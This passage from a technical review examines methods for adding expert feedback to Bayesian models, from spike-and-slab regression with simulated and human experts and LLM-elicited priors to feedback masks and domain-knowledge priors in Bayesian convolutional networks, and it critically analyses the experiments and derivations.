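The first simulations used 10 training points and between 12 and 200 variables, 10 of them relevant. A simulated expert gave up to 50 replies, and Daee and colleagues averaged the test error over 100 runs. Chosen questions reduced the error faster than random ones for both kinds of reply and every number of variables. With 200 variables, the error was still high after 50 random questions, which is unsurprising when only one variable in twenty is relevant.

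They then fixed the number of variables at 100 and varied the number of training points. With fewer than 10 points, choosing the questions began to help only after 20 to 30 replies, presumably because the model was too inaccurate to guide the choice. Between 10 and 30 points, it helped from the first replies. Above 30 points, the error was low after a few replies under either strategy. Feedback therefore helped most when there were too few training points to determine the model, but choosing the questions well required some training points.

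These conditions favoured the method because the algorithm used the true noise variance, slab variance and proportion of relevant variables, and the feedback model matched the simulated expert.

In the version with 10 training points and 100 variables, training error rose as the expert reported more coefficients, while test error fell. Before any feedback, the model was flexible enough to fit the ten labels closely, including their noise. Its mean squared error on them was well below 1, whereas the true coefficients would leave an error of about 1, the variance of the noise. The expert's reports moved the coefficients away from the best fit to those ten labels and towards their true values, so training and test error converged. Rising training error therefore doesn't show whether feedback is good or bad in this setting, since wrong reports would also worsen the training fit.

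### Predicting ratings from reviews

In a test on real data, Daee and colleagues predicted star ratings from the words in Amazon reviews of kitchen appliances and Yelp reviews of restaurants. The Amazon data had 824 words and word pairs as variables, and the Yelp data had 465 words. In each run, they trained the model on 100 reviews and tested it on 1,000 others. They simulated an expert by fitting a spike-and-slab model to the remaining thousands of reviews. The simulated expert answered "relevant" for variables with an inclusion probability above 0.9, answered "irrelevant" for those below 0.1, and gave no reply for the rest.

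They also compared asking questions with collecting more labelled reviews, chosen either at random or by an algorithm that selected the most informative ones. The table gives the number of questions or extra reviews needed to reach a given mean squared error, averaged over 100 runs.

| Data and target error | Chosen questions | Random questions | Chosen reviews | Random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
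| Yelp, 1.20 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| Yelp, 1.18 | 25 | 185 | 12 | 94 |
| Yelp, 1.16 | 85 | 324 | 44 | 241 |
| Amazon, 2.00 | 19 | 152 | 7 | 15 |
| Amazon, 1.95 | 43 | over 200 | 43 | 44 |
| Amazon, 1.90 | 95 | over 200 | 92 | 98 |

On Yelp, 25 chosen questions reduced the error as much as 94 random reviews did. On Amazon, a chosen question helped about as much as one random review. The absolute gains were small. The Yelp error started at 1.2036, so reaching 1.16 was an improvement of less than 4 per cent. The simulated expert also had an unrealistic advantage, because its opinions came from thousands of reviews of the same kind, analysed with the same type of model. The experiment shows how efficiently the algorithm can extract knowledge, but it does not show whether people have that knowledge.

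Daee and colleagues tested this with ten university students and researchers, who each marked all 824 Amazon words as relevant, not relevant or uncertain. The algorithm then selected words and looked up the participant's answers, in 40 runs with different training reviews. Feedback on the words it selected led to lower error than feedback on random words for all ten participants. The difference was statistically significant after the first reply, even with a correction for 200 comparisons, and about 200 replies provided most of the benefit of each participant's feedback.

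The significance tests compare two orders of asking for feedback. They do not compare feedback with no feedback, although the error did fall as the participants' answers came in. Daee and colleagues lowered π from 0.9 to 0.7 for this study but did not estimate it from the participants' answers. The prior inclusion probability was 0.3, so if the labels gave no evidence about a word, a "relevant" reply raised its inclusion probability to exactly 0.5. With π at 0.9, the same reply would have raised it to 0.79.

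### Predicting how cancer cells respond to drugs

Kitchen reviews are easy to interpret and collect. In *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*, Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017) applied the approach where labels are scarce. They had cell samples from 51 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and predicted how strongly each sample would respond to 12 drugs. The variables were 3,025 mutations and 7 chromosome markers. A senior researcher and a doctoral candidate filled in a form on 168 of these variables for each drug (2,016 drug-variable pairs in all) without consulting databases.

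The experts could also say whether a variable went with a stronger or a weaker response. In the feedback model for direction, which resembles the one for relevance, the expert names the correct sign of the coefficient with probability π. Sundin and colleagues gave π a Beta(9, 1) prior, which has a mean of 0.9, so its posterior depends on how well the replies agree with the patients' data. The patients' data therefore provide evidence about the experts' accuracy, although 51 patients provide little of it. No such evidence was available when the noise of masked gradients was estimated from the gradients alone.

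| Reply | Senior researcher | Doctoral candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, positive effect | 192 | 47 |
| Relevant, negative effect | 14 | 34 |
| Relevant, direction unknown | 26 | 372 |
| Not relevant | 13 | 0 |
| I don't know | 1,771 | 1,563 |

The senior researcher's replies reduced the mean squared error from 0.93 to 0.86, or by 8 per cent, while the doctoral candidate's reduced it only to 0.92. Predicting the average response for every patient gave an error of 1.06, so learning from the genetic data had reduced the error by 0.13, and the senior researcher's replies reduced it by a further 0.07, about half as much.

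This gain depended on the senior researcher's replies about direction. When Sundin and colleagues treated those replies as plain "relevant" ones, the error went back to 0.93, the same as without feedback. This is because a "relevant" reply leaves the slab of a coefficient's prior centred on zero, so the model must still estimate the sign from the labels. A "positive" reply from an expert with π = 0.9 moves the slab's mean from zero to 0.64 of its standard deviation. Feedback masks cannot convey direction, because they can only push a variable's influence towards zero.

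Sundin and colleagues write that the predictions improved for all 12 drugs, but their results for individual drugs support this only if one uses the better expert for each drug. With the senior researcher's replies, the error rose for two drugs (for idelalisib, from 1.12 to 1.25) and stayed the same for a third. With the doctoral candidate's replies, it rose for four, including all three drugs that block the protein MEK. The experts had said that their answers applied to every drug with the same target, so one mistaken judgement could worsen the predictions for a whole group, and the 12 drugs are closer to four independent tests than to 12.

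Because "I don't know" was by far the most common answer, Sundin and colleagues also tried a second method of choosing questions, which uses the expert's earlier replies and databases of drug targets and biological pathways to learn which pairs the expert is likely to know about. To achieve half of the total improvement from the senior researcher's feedback, random questioning needed 1,139 questions, expected information gain needed 496, and the new method needed 191. For the doctoral candidate, random questioning needed 1,228 and the new method 562, but expected information gain needed only 43. Two experts are too few to show which method would work better for another expert. Both experts had also seen the patient data before, so some of their "prior" knowledge may have come from the labels the model was predicting. The journal version, *Improving genomics-based predictions for precision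 medicine through active elicitation of expert knowledge*, still uses Bayesian experimental design to choose questions.

### Work of 2025 and 2026

Later work still brings in expert knowledge through the inclusion probability and keeps the reply-accuracy parameter. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) applies the idea to graphs of cause and effect. In its simulations, an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time helps to recover the graph, and choosing questions by experimental design again works better than choosing them at random. More reliable experts change the result more, as the feedback model implies.

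In *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection*, Alexander and Mortveit (2026) collect all the expert opinions in advance and look for the single most probable set of variables. If the experts' combined probability that a variable belongs is e, including it adds log(e/(1 − e)) to the log posterior. For e = 0.05 this is −2.9, so the variable is included only if it reduces the squared error by at least 5.9 times the noise variance. They combine several experts' opinions by computing the probability that a majority would vote for inclusion. Three experts who each say 0.7 give a combined probability of 0.78. Bayes' rule with an even prior and three independent replies of accuracy 0.7 would give 0.93, but if the three experts are repeating one shared opinion, the probability should stay at 0.7. Alexander and Mortveit had not yet reported any experiments,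 so nobody knows how well the majority rule works in practice.

Two other papers of 2026 replace the human expert, who would tire of rating a thousand variables, with a language model. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, ask the model to rate each variable from 1 to 5 and make the variable's prior inclusion probability proportional to the rating raised to a power η. At η = 0 the ratings have no effect, and the prior on η gives this value a probability of one half. The labels then determine how much the ratings count, because a high η fits well only if highly rated variables are useful. In simulations with 1,000 variables, accurate ratings cut the error in the coefficients to a quarter, and random ratings did almost no harm. On data from heart-surgery patients at risk of kidney injury, the method reduced the error of spike-and-slab regression by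 5 per cent on average across five groups. Using inclusion probabilities taken directly from the language model's output increased the error in all five.

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) examines the equivalent of value feedback, in which a language model states an expected value and an uncertainty for each coefficient. Across 18 external problems, the stated values clearly helped on six and hurt on four. Much of the error arose because the language models reported each variable's effect on its own rather than its effect with the other variables held fixed. Their stated uncertainties were also unreliable, and using the data to choose the prior's strength instead reduced the harm from wrong values to a quarter of what it was under a standard prior. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, because the errors of different answers had correlations of 0.92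 to 0.99, even between models from different companies.

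## Feedback on image regions in a Bayesian neural network

In the sparse regressions, an expert could judge a variable once for all patients because it meant the same thing for each of them. But the same pixel may show a coloured patch in one skin photograph and the lesion in the next, so a person has to mark the region to ignore in each photograph. In 2021, Bekkemoen and Langseth proposed a way to add these feedback masks to the evidence about a Bayesian neural network's weights. Their derivation replaces the quantity that the masks are about with one that is easier to compute, and it is doubtful whether the result still follows Bayes' rule.

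### From a trained network to a set of masks

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image. The strength of each filter's response varies by position, and the grid of its responses is called a feature map. In the Bayesian version, every filter weight has a mean and a variance instead of a single value. Bekkemoen and Langseth give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, then fit the means and variances to the labels by variational inference.

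The trained network classifies some of its training images, and an attribution method such as Grad-CAM shows an annotator which regions mattered. The annotator accepts the explanation or masks the irrelevant regions. Fine-tuning then continues training the network from its existing weights, using all the labelled images, of which only a few need masks.

Bekkemoen and Langseth point out that anyone who knew the irrelevant features in advance could preprocess the images instead of using a new method. They randomly choose which images to annotate and leave open how to measure the value of asking about one explanation over another, so they have no counterpart to the expected information gain that Daee and colleagues used. The annotator can only reject regions, and cannot indicate that the network should have relied on other regions instead.

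### Why the gradient is hard to use as evidence

The obvious statement to add to the evidence is the one behind the penalty of Ross and colleagues, that the gradient on every masked pixel is zero. For an image X with mask F, the masked gradient is

H = F × ∂(ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + …) / ∂X,

where ŷⱼ is the network's raw score for class j, before conversion to a probability. The enlarged evidence would consist of the labels and "H = 0" for each masked image.

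Using it requires the probability density of H at zero. In a model with one layer, the gradient is a weight, so it is Gaussian whenever the weights are. With two layers, each path from a pixel to the output contributes the product of two weights, and a product of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. Most networks also contain rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero, so the weights also determine whether a path contributes. Bekkemoen and Langseth conclude that the distribution of H is unknown and hard to derive.

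The sum of raw scores can also hide a patch's effect on the prediction. If the scores pass through a softmax, as is usual, the class probabilities depend only on the differences between them. A patch that raises the "benign" score by 3 and lowers the "malignant" score by 3 changes the prediction a great deal but leaves the sum unchanged, so H would be zero. Ross and colleagues summed log probabilities instead. With two classes, that sum misses the prediction's dependence on the patch only where both classes are equally likely.

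### Moving the feedback to the last convolutional layer

Bekkemoen and Langseth therefore replace gradients with activations. An activation here is a filter's response at one position, before the rectified linear unit. It is a weighted sum of inputs z from the layer below. If the inputs are given and the weights are independent Gaussians with means μ and variances σ², the activation is Gaussian too, with

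mean γ = Σ zμ and variance δ = Σ z²σ²,

plus the mean and variance of a bias term. This result is the basis of the local reparameterisation trick, which Kingma, Salimans and Welling published in 2015 to speed up training. Sampling activations directly is cheaper than sampling a new set of weights for every image. Bekkemoen and Langseth use it for a different purpose, to obtain a quantity whose density at zero has a formula.

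They apply it to the last convolutional layer, which responds to the most abstract features but still keeps track of position. Three steps turn a mask into a list of activations:

1. The algorithm shrinks the mask to the grid of the feature maps. A cell of the grid gets a 1 if any pixel in it was marked.
2. It selects the activations in the marked cells, in every feature map.
3. It discards those that don't affect the output, which it recognises by a gradient of exactly zero. Rectified linear units block negative activations, and max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so this removes many of them.

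The new evidence is "a_F = 0", where a_F stands for the remaining activations. Training on it also takes less computation than penalising input gradients, because it requires no second derivatives.

The activations are only approximately independent Gaussians. The inputs z depend on uncertain weights in earlier layers, so they are random too, and the formula holds for one sampled set of inputs at a time. A filter also uses the same weights at every position, so two neighbouring cells that show the same plain green area of a patch may have nearly the same activation, whatever the weights are. The method still counts them as two separate observations.

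### The fine-tuning objective

For one image with label y, out of n training images, the loss is

KL(q ‖ p(w))/n − E_q[log p(y | a_F = 0, a_rest) + log p(a_F = 0 | X, a_rest)],

where q is the approximate distribution, w stands for the weights and a_rest for all the other activations. The KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the prior. Sampling gives an estimate of the average over q.

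In the first term in brackets, the network predicts the label with the masked activations set to zero, so its later layers have to learn to classify the photograph without them. When the network is in use, nobody supplies a mask to zero the activations over a patch, so the second term trains the filters to produce values near zero there. For an image without a mask, the second term disappears and the loss is the same as in ordinary training.

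For a single masked activation with mean γ and variance δ, the second term adds the following to the loss:

γ²/(2δ) + ½ log(2πδ).

### Does the method need a penalty weight?

Bekkemoen and Langseth's loss contains a weight on the feedback penalty, although they write that they need no hyperparameter for it because the objective itself trades off complexity against data. The loss multiplies the squared mean activation by 1/(2δ), just as Ross and colleagues multiplied each squared gradient by λ₁. The feedback strength therefore depends on the uncertainty in the network's weights.

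Suppose a masked activation has two inputs, 1 and 2, whose weights have means of 0.5 and 0.3 and standard deviations of 0.1. Ignoring the bias, the activation has a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 0.05, so the penalty weight is 10. With standard deviations of 0.3, the variance would be 0.45 and the penalty weight 1.1. The same mask from a dermatologist therefore pushes the mean towards zero nine times as hard when the standard deviations are 0.1 as when they are 0.3. In an ordinary Bayesian update, by contrast, a reply moves an uncertain weight further than a certain one.

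Bekkemoen and Langseth compute the feedback term from the density at zero under q, the distribution they are fitting, so the term is not a fixed likelihood. Given the weights and the image, an activation is a definite number, and the statement that it equals zero is either true or false. To get a usable likelihood, one could assume that the annotator's statement has Gaussian noise with a fixed variance s². The loss would then be the negative log-likelihood averaged over q, which is (γ² + δ)/(2s²) + ½ log(2πs²).

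The difference shows up when the variance changes. This table continues the example, with s² set to 0.05 for the fixed likelihood.

| Masked activation | Loss, density taken from q | Loss, fixed noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1.1, variance 0.05 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| Mean 1.1, variance 0.45 | 1.9 | 16.0 |
| Mean 0.55, variance 0.05 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Mean 0, variance 0.05 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

With the density taken from q, making the weights three times as uncertain reduces the loss more than halving the activation does. With a fixed likelihood, the extra uncertainty would increase the loss. The KL term penalizes the extra uncertainty, but for these two weights it adds only 5.8 to the loss, once for the whole training set, whereas the loss falls by 9.7 for every masked photograph that produces this activation. Noisier weights also make the label predictions worse, which may be enough to prevent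 the problem. Bekkemoen and Langseth do not report how the variances changed during fine-tuning. Once the mean reaches zero, shrinking the variance instead reduces the loss without limit, as it did when an algorithm learned the noise of masked gradients.

The variational objective is a lower bound on log p(D) only if the likelihood doesn't depend on q. Here it does, so the fine-tuned distribution is not an approximate posterior in the strict sense, even though Bekkemoen and Langseth call the objective "mathematically grounded". A related problem is that Bayes' rule holds the evidence fixed while the parameters vary, but the third step of the mask procedure lets the evidence change. Which activations affect the output depends on the current weights, so an activation that drops below zero during fine-tuning is no longer part of the evidence.

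Choices unrelated to the annotator also change the strength of the feedback. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that Bekkemoen and Langseth used for their photographs, usually has 256 feature maps in its last convolutional layer. One marked cell can therefore add up to 256 "observations" for a photograph with a single label, and a network with half as many maps would give the same mask about half the weight. The prior's standard deviation and the length of fine-tuning also affect the strength. The method has no setting for how often the annotator is right, like the probability π in the sparse regressions, so it cannot treat one person's masks as less reliable than another's.

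### Whether a zero activation means a zero attribution

The annotator's reply is about attributions, but the added evidence is about activations, and either can be zero when the other is not. If an activation equals z − 1, where z measures the colour at that position, it is zero at z = 1, but a slightly stronger colour would still change it. An activation that is always 5 has zero gradient with respect to the image, yet the method would push it to zero.

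A patch can also affect the output when every activation over it is zero. Suppose one feature map has an activation of 1 on bare skin and 0 on a patch, and the later layers multiply this value by 2 and add it to the "malignant" score. Covering some skin with a patch then lowers the score by 2, even though the activations over the patch are exactly zero, as the evidence requires. The gradient penalty had a similar weakness, since a slope of zero at the training examples does not prevent the output from changing when a patch is added. AlexNet here also includes batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales activations. If this step comes between the convolution and the rectified linear unit, as is usual, it generally changes an activation of zero to some other value before the next layer.

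Another mismatch is that each activation depends on an area of the image much larger than its own cell. In the standard AlexNet, neighbouring activations in the last convolutional layer are 16 pixels apart, but each depends on an area up to 163 pixels wide. One of the experiments used photographs 227 pixels wide. An activation well outside the masked cells can therefore respond to the patch, and the added evidence does not constrain it. The masked activations may also respond to part of the lesion, so forcing them to zero can remove useful information.

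### Experiments on digits and pets

Bekkemoen and Langseth tested the method on Decoy MNIST, Dogs vs. Cats photographs, and images of skin lesions. No one viewed an explanation and gave feedback on it in any of these tests. For Dogs vs. Cats, the pretrained segmentation network DeepLabV3 outlined the animals, and everything outside the outline counted as irrelevant. They do not say who or what made the masks for the other two datasets, though the squares in Decoy MNIST have known positions. They also report no repeated runs or error bars.

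This version of Decoy MNIST has a grey square in all four corners of each picture instead of one. LeNet, a small convolutional network, reached 72.5 per cent accuracy on the shifted test set, where the squares' shades are random. After 17 passes through the training data with masks on 189 of the 54,000 pictures, accuracy rose to 97.0 per cent. The same kind of network trained without decoys reached 98.7 per cent, so the masks recovered 94 per cent of the lost accuracy.

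This is the strongest result in the paper, and it took few masks. Bekkemoen and Langseth note that in most earlier work every training image had one. But Ross and colleagues had needed only 50 masks in their simplest test when every training batch included some, whereas here batches of 256 pictures contained fewer than one masked picture on average. The network without feedback had trained for only one pass. Training it for the other 17 passes without masks would probably not have made it ignore a square that predicts the digit perfectly, but the paper does not give the accuracy of such a network.

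On Dogs vs. Cats, which has no obvious spurious feature, accuracy rose only from 0.886 to 0.894 with masks on 1,012 of 22,500 training photographs. That is 20 more correct answers on 2,500 test photographs, and sampling error alone is about 0.6 percentage points for each accuracy. The masks excluded only the background, but after fine-tuning the heatmaps also concentrated on the animals' faces rather than their whole bodies.

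Bekkemoen and Langseth evaluated explanations from four attribution methods on test images. They computed the share of attribution that falls inside the mask, which is one minus the agreement with human masks. Saliency uses the size of the input gradient, and DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference image. Each cell gives the share before and after feedback, and lower values are better.

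| Attribution method | Decoy MNIST | Dogs vs. Cats | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.080 → 0.031 | 0.396 → 0.384 | 0.154 → 0.111 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.078 → 0.019 | 0.405 → 0.407 | 0.145 → 0.124 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.063 → 0.025 | 0.441 → 0.379 | 0.221 → 0.071 |
| Occlusion | 0.181 → 0.050 | 0.393 → 0.380 | 0.250 → 0.148 |

The overlap fell in every case except DeepLIFT on Dogs vs. Cats, where it rose slightly. On both sets of photographs, it fell most under Grad-CAM, by 14 per cent for the pets and 68 per cent for the skin lesions. Grad-CAM usually builds its heatmap from the activations of the last convolutional layer, which fine-tuning pushes towards zero, so a large improvement under Grad-CAM follows almost directly from the fine-tuning. Under DeepLIFT, which traces the output back through the whole network to the pixels, the overlap on the skin lesions fell by only 14 per cent.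 It fell by 41 per cent under occlusion, which is a more independent check because it depends only on the output.

The Decoy MNIST figures also show that a low overlap between attribution and the decoys does not prove that the network ignores them. The four decoy squares cover 8.2 per cent of the picture, so attribution spread evenly over all the pixels would give an overlap of 0.082. Before feedback, saliency, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM all gave lower overlaps than that, although the decoys were reducing the network's accuracy by a quarter. Only occlusion gave an overlap above 0.082.

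### The skin-lesion experiment

The skin data came from Rieger and colleagues, who had already used a penalty on explanations to make a classifier ignore the patches. The data, selected from the ISIC archive, include 19,370 benign photographs, 48 per cent of them with patches, and 2,284 malignant ones. Bekkemoen and Langseth added masks to 292 training photographs and fine-tuned for a single pass, or about 77 weight updates.

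They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall (the share of malignant lesions detected) and the share of benign lesions classified as benign. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.815 to 0.799 on the full test set but rose from 0.702 to 0.721 on test data without patches. Recall fell from 0.904 to 0.798. These recall figures are the same with and without the patched photographs because no malignant photograph has a patch. Precision, the share of "malignant" predictions that are correct, rose from 0.280 to 0.320 on the full test set and from 0.289 to 0.335 without patches. Bekkemoen and Langseth take the rise in balanced accuracy without patches, together with the heatmaps, as evidence that the corrected network is more trustworthy.

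We can estimate the number of photographs behind each published rate. The test set had 1,083 photographs, about 114 of them malignant. A precision of 0.289 in the second test is possible only if the test left out the benign photographs with patches, because painting out the patches and keeping the photographs would have given about 0.18. Subtracting the second test's counts from the first's therefore gives the counts for the photographs with patches. Rounding may put some counts off by one or two.

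| Photographs predicted to be malignant | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant (about 114) | 103 | 91 |
| Benign, no patch (about 508) | 254 | 181 |
| Benign, with a patch (about 460) | 11 | 12 |

Feedback hardly changed the predictions for the photographs with patches. The network classified more than 97 per cent of them as benign both before and after fine-tuning, but afterwards it classified only 64 per cent of the benign photographs without patches as benign. The lesions in the photographs with patches may be easier to recognise. However, when Nauta and colleagues painted the patches out of benign photographs, their network reclassified 21.1 per cent as malignant. If the fine-tuned network had stopped using the patches, it might be expected to misclassify many more than 12 of the 460 photographs with patches, though the two networks differ.

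The network made fewer "malignant" predictions for photographs without patches, both correct and incorrect. Raising the probability threshold for predicting "malignant" would also have lowered both counts, without any masks. With only 114 malignant photographs, each balanced accuracy has a sampling error of about two percentage points, which is as large as either reported change. The evidence that this network relies less on patches therefore comes from the attributions, not its predictions. Pasting patches into malignant photographs, as Nauta and colleagues did, would have tested this reliance directly.

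Fine-tuning changed how the network classified malignant lesions, even though neither the masks nor the Bayesian derivation concerned them. The network detected 12 fewer cancers afterwards.

Bekkemoen and Langseth's main argument for a Bayesian network is that ordinary networks are overconfident. They report no measure of calibration (how well the predicted probabilities match the frequency of correct answers), so this argument is untested. They also do not compare their method with the penalty of Ross and colleagues or with the same correction in a non-Bayesian network.

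### The 2024 revision

All the figures above come from the 2021 version. In November 2024, Bekkemoen and Langseth revised the paper and retitled it *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*. The new abstract reports tests on four datasets instead of three. The method improved predictions when a network had overfitted to spurious features or was uncertain which features to focus on. It also did better than adding training images with the spurious features masked out.

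That comparison matters because the 2021 paper named preprocessing as the simple alternative when the irrelevant features are known. Painting out a patch needs no Bayesian network and no assumption about activations, so a more complicated method should at least do better. However, the abstract gives no figures and does not say on which datasets the method did better.

The 2021 version presented the method as a way for an annotator to respond to a model's explanations. The revised abstract of 2024 also changes this aim to adding domain knowledge and correcting the model's focus, without mentioning an annotator. The new description fits the 2021 experiments better, because a program had made at least some of the masks and no annotator had seen an explanation.

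### Later Bayesian work

No later method appears to add feedback masks to the likelihood of a Bayesian neural network in this way. The closest work puts human knowledge into the prior. Bekkemoen and Langseth state in the revised abstract that specifying domain knowledge through distributions over weights is infeasible, and nobody could write down by hand which values of millions of weights make a network ignore patches. In *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024) instead find the distribution with variational inference. A person expresses the knowledge as a loss function, and the algorithm produces a prior that gives high probability to weights with a low loss. A penalty on masked gradients is a loss function, so this method could in principle use it.

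This order avoids the circularity in the feedback term because the prior is fixed before the network sees the labels. The gain in accuracy may be modest. An earlier workshop version, *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge*, reports better results than standard Bayesian neural networks, but only comparable results to non-Bayesian methods that use the same kind of knowledge.

*Controlled Direct Effect Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* describes a prior on how the output changes when a user alters the input in a specified way. For a network that distinguishes day from night, the user might state that brightening the image should never make "day" less likely. For skin photographs, the user could state that adding a patch should not change the output. This statement concerns the patch's actual effect, which can be nonzero even when the gradient or activation is zero. However, someone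 must be able to produce the altered photographs.

Other work makes Bayesian neural networks easier to explain without using human feedback. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), the weights have a distribution, so the attributions do too. In *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026) build explanations into the network by tracing the paths from input to output that remain active after most weights have been removed. Their network classified MNIST digits with 97 per cent accuracy using only 935 weights. With so few, a person could conceivably judge individual connections, as the experts in the sparse regressions judged individual variables, but Høyheim and colleagues present the explanations themselves as their main contribution.

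## What a prior over explanations can be a prior over

Researchers have expressed human knowledge about explanations as priors over four different objects: a network's weights, the relevance of its inputs, the function it computes, and the coefficients of a separate model that explains it. Changing any of the first three changes the network's predictions, whereas changing the coefficients changes only the explanation a user receives.

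### Weights

In a linear model, the gradient with respect to an input is that input's coefficient, so a prior on the coefficients is also a prior on the attributions. In the regression with two identical inputs and label information of 10, giving w₂ a prior variance of 0.01 instead of 1 moves the two posterior means almost exactly as far as feedback with a precision of 100 did. The prediction falls only from 0.95 to 0.91 for an example in which both inputs equal 1, but from 0.48 to 0.01 for an example in which only x₂ equals 1. The new prior therefore affects predictions mainly where the two inputs differ, as they would in a shifted test set.

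A hidden layer complicates this. Consider a network with 100 hidden units, no nonlinearity, and independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 in both layers. The gradient with respect to input i is a sum over the hidden units,

gᵢ = Σₖ vₖuₖᵢ,

where uₖᵢ is the weight from the input to unit k and vₖ is the weight from that unit to the output. Each product has a variance of 0.1² × 0.1² = 0.0001. A hundred of them add up to 0.01, so the gradient has a standard deviation of 0.1. This is the same for every input, which means that the prior expects attributions of equal size on a coloured patch and on a lesion. It also depends on the architecture. With 400 hidden units the standard deviation would be 0.2, although nobody has changed their mind about the inputs.

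Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, call a Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight and no correlations the de facto standard. To find a better one, they examined the weights of networks trained without a prior. In fully connected networks, extreme weights were more common than in a Gaussian distribution, and in convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter were correlated. Priors with these properties classified images more accurately than the standard one, but their effect on calibration was mixed. The choice of weight prior therefore affects predictions even when nobody has beliefs about particular weights.

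We can also give different inputs different priors. If the weights leaving one input have a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the standard deviation of its gradient also falls to 0.001. This would suit a table of patient data in which the model should ignore one column, such as the hospital's reference number. It does not suit skin photographs in which the model should ignore the patch, because the patch moves from one image to the next and, in a convolutional network, no weight belongs to a single pixel.

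### Relevance and signal strength

A scientist may have no opinion about individual inputs but still know roughly how many of them matter and how much of the outcome they can explain. *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals* (Cui, Havulinna and colleagues, 2020) turns both beliefs into a prior for a neural network. Its main example is genetics, where less than 2 per cent of the genome codes for genes and a single gene may explain 1 per cent of the variation in a trait.

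For the number of relevant inputs, they adapt the spike-and-slab prior to the network's first layer. One inclusion indicator γᵢ switches all the weights leaving input i on or off. If 400 indicators were independent, each with a probability of 0.05, the number of relevant inputs would have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.4, whether or not the expert is that sure. Cui and colleagues instead let the expert choose a distribution p(m) for the number m, such as equal probability from 0 to 30 and a steep fall above 30. They then divide p(m) equally among all sets of m inputs:

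p(γ₁, …, γ_D) = p(m) / C(D, m),

where D is the number of inputs and C(D, m) is the number of ways to choose m of them.

The indicators now depend on one another, and Cui and colleagues argue that including correct inputs therefore helps to remove false ones. The formula supports this only in part. When m other inputs are already in the model, the prior odds of including one more are

[p(m + 1) / p(m)] × (m + 1) / (D − m).

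With the distribution just described and 400 inputs, these odds are 0.0025 when no other input is in the model and 0.055 when 20 are. They fall to 0.007 when 30 are, because the next input would exceed the expert's upper limit. The independent prior gives odds of 0.053 throughout, so the new prior makes it harder to add the first few inputs and any beyond the limit. In a simulation with these settings and 20 true signals, the new prior was as accurate as the ordinary spike-and-slab prior when there was little noise and more accurate when there was a lot.

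The second belief is about the proportion of variance explained, which is the variance of the network's output divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. Suppose the linear network above has 100 independent inputs, each with variance 1. Its output then has a variance of about 100 × 0.1² = 1, so if the noise variance is also 1, the inputs explain about half the variation under this prior. If a geneticist expects them to explain 1 per cent, each gradient would need a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1. A belief about signal strength is therefore a belief about the overall size of the attributions. Nonlinear networks have no such simple formula, so Cui and colleagues draw networks from the prior, compute the proportion each one explains, and adjust the scale of the weights until the proportions match the expert's distribution.

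They tested the combined prior on seven public datasets, to which they had added 100 irrelevant inputs and enough noise to limit the explainable variance to 20 per cent. It gave the most accurate predictions on five of the seven. The benefit was largest when there were few examples. On a dataset of about 300 yachts, using the two beliefs raised the proportion of test variance explained from 0.112 to 0.186. With 20,000 examples of Californian housing, the proportion rose only from 0.138 to 0.141. The beliefs were also certain to be correct, because the researchers had added the noise and the irrelevant inputs themselves.

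A more realistic test used genetic data from 4,620 people to predict the levels of six substances in the blood, each from the variants in one gene. Cui and colleagues took the expected signal strength from an earlier study and assumed that fewer than 20 per cent of the variants in each gene mattered. Adding the signal strength improved accuracy for all six genes. For one of them, APOA5, only the network that used both assumptions did better than predicting the average for everyone.

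This prior treats all sets of inputs of the same size as equally probable, so it cannot represent a reply that one particular input is irrelevant. Cui and colleagues note that this assumption is easy to relax, but relevance would still be a property of an input position.

### Functions

Human knowledge about moving patches concerns what the network does on particular images, and Sam and colleagues build their prior from statements of this kind. One of their knowledge losses, φ, is the squared length of the gradient on an image's background pixels. The background can differ between images, and the images need masks but no labels.

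They start from a standard Gaussian prior on the weights, p(w), and treat the loss on each unlabelled image xᵢ as if someone had observed it to be zero with Gaussian noise of variance τ²:

p(w | φ) ∝ p(w) × Πᵢ exp(−φ(w, xᵢ)² / (2τ²)).

Variational inference approximates the result with a Gaussian distribution over the weights, which then becomes the prior for learning from labels. A very large τ gives back the original prior. Because φ is a squared gradient, the exponent contains the gradient's fourth power. Halving a gradient reduces the penalty to a sixteenth, compared with a quarter under the loss of Ross and colleagues, so this prior penalizes small gradients only slightly and large ones heavily.

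Accuracy on the shifted Decoy MNIST test set was 78.2 per cent with this prior and 76.4 per cent with a standard one (standard errors 0.4 and 0.7 points). The gain is small compared with the original experiments, where the gradient penalty solved the problem almost completely, though the networks and training differed. The average φ fell from 1.06 to 0.44.

Sam and colleagues also measured φ in networks drawn directly from the two priors, before any training on labels, and found 0.019 with the new prior and 0.262 with the standard one. The new prior cut φ by a factor of 14 before training but only by a factor of 2.4 afterwards, probably because a network can keep φ low by responding weakly to everything. Once it has to tell digits apart to fit the labels, the grey square is again an easy way to do so. Sam and colleagues use another setting, β, to weight the prior against the fit to the labels,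 so the strength of the human knowledge still has to be tuned.

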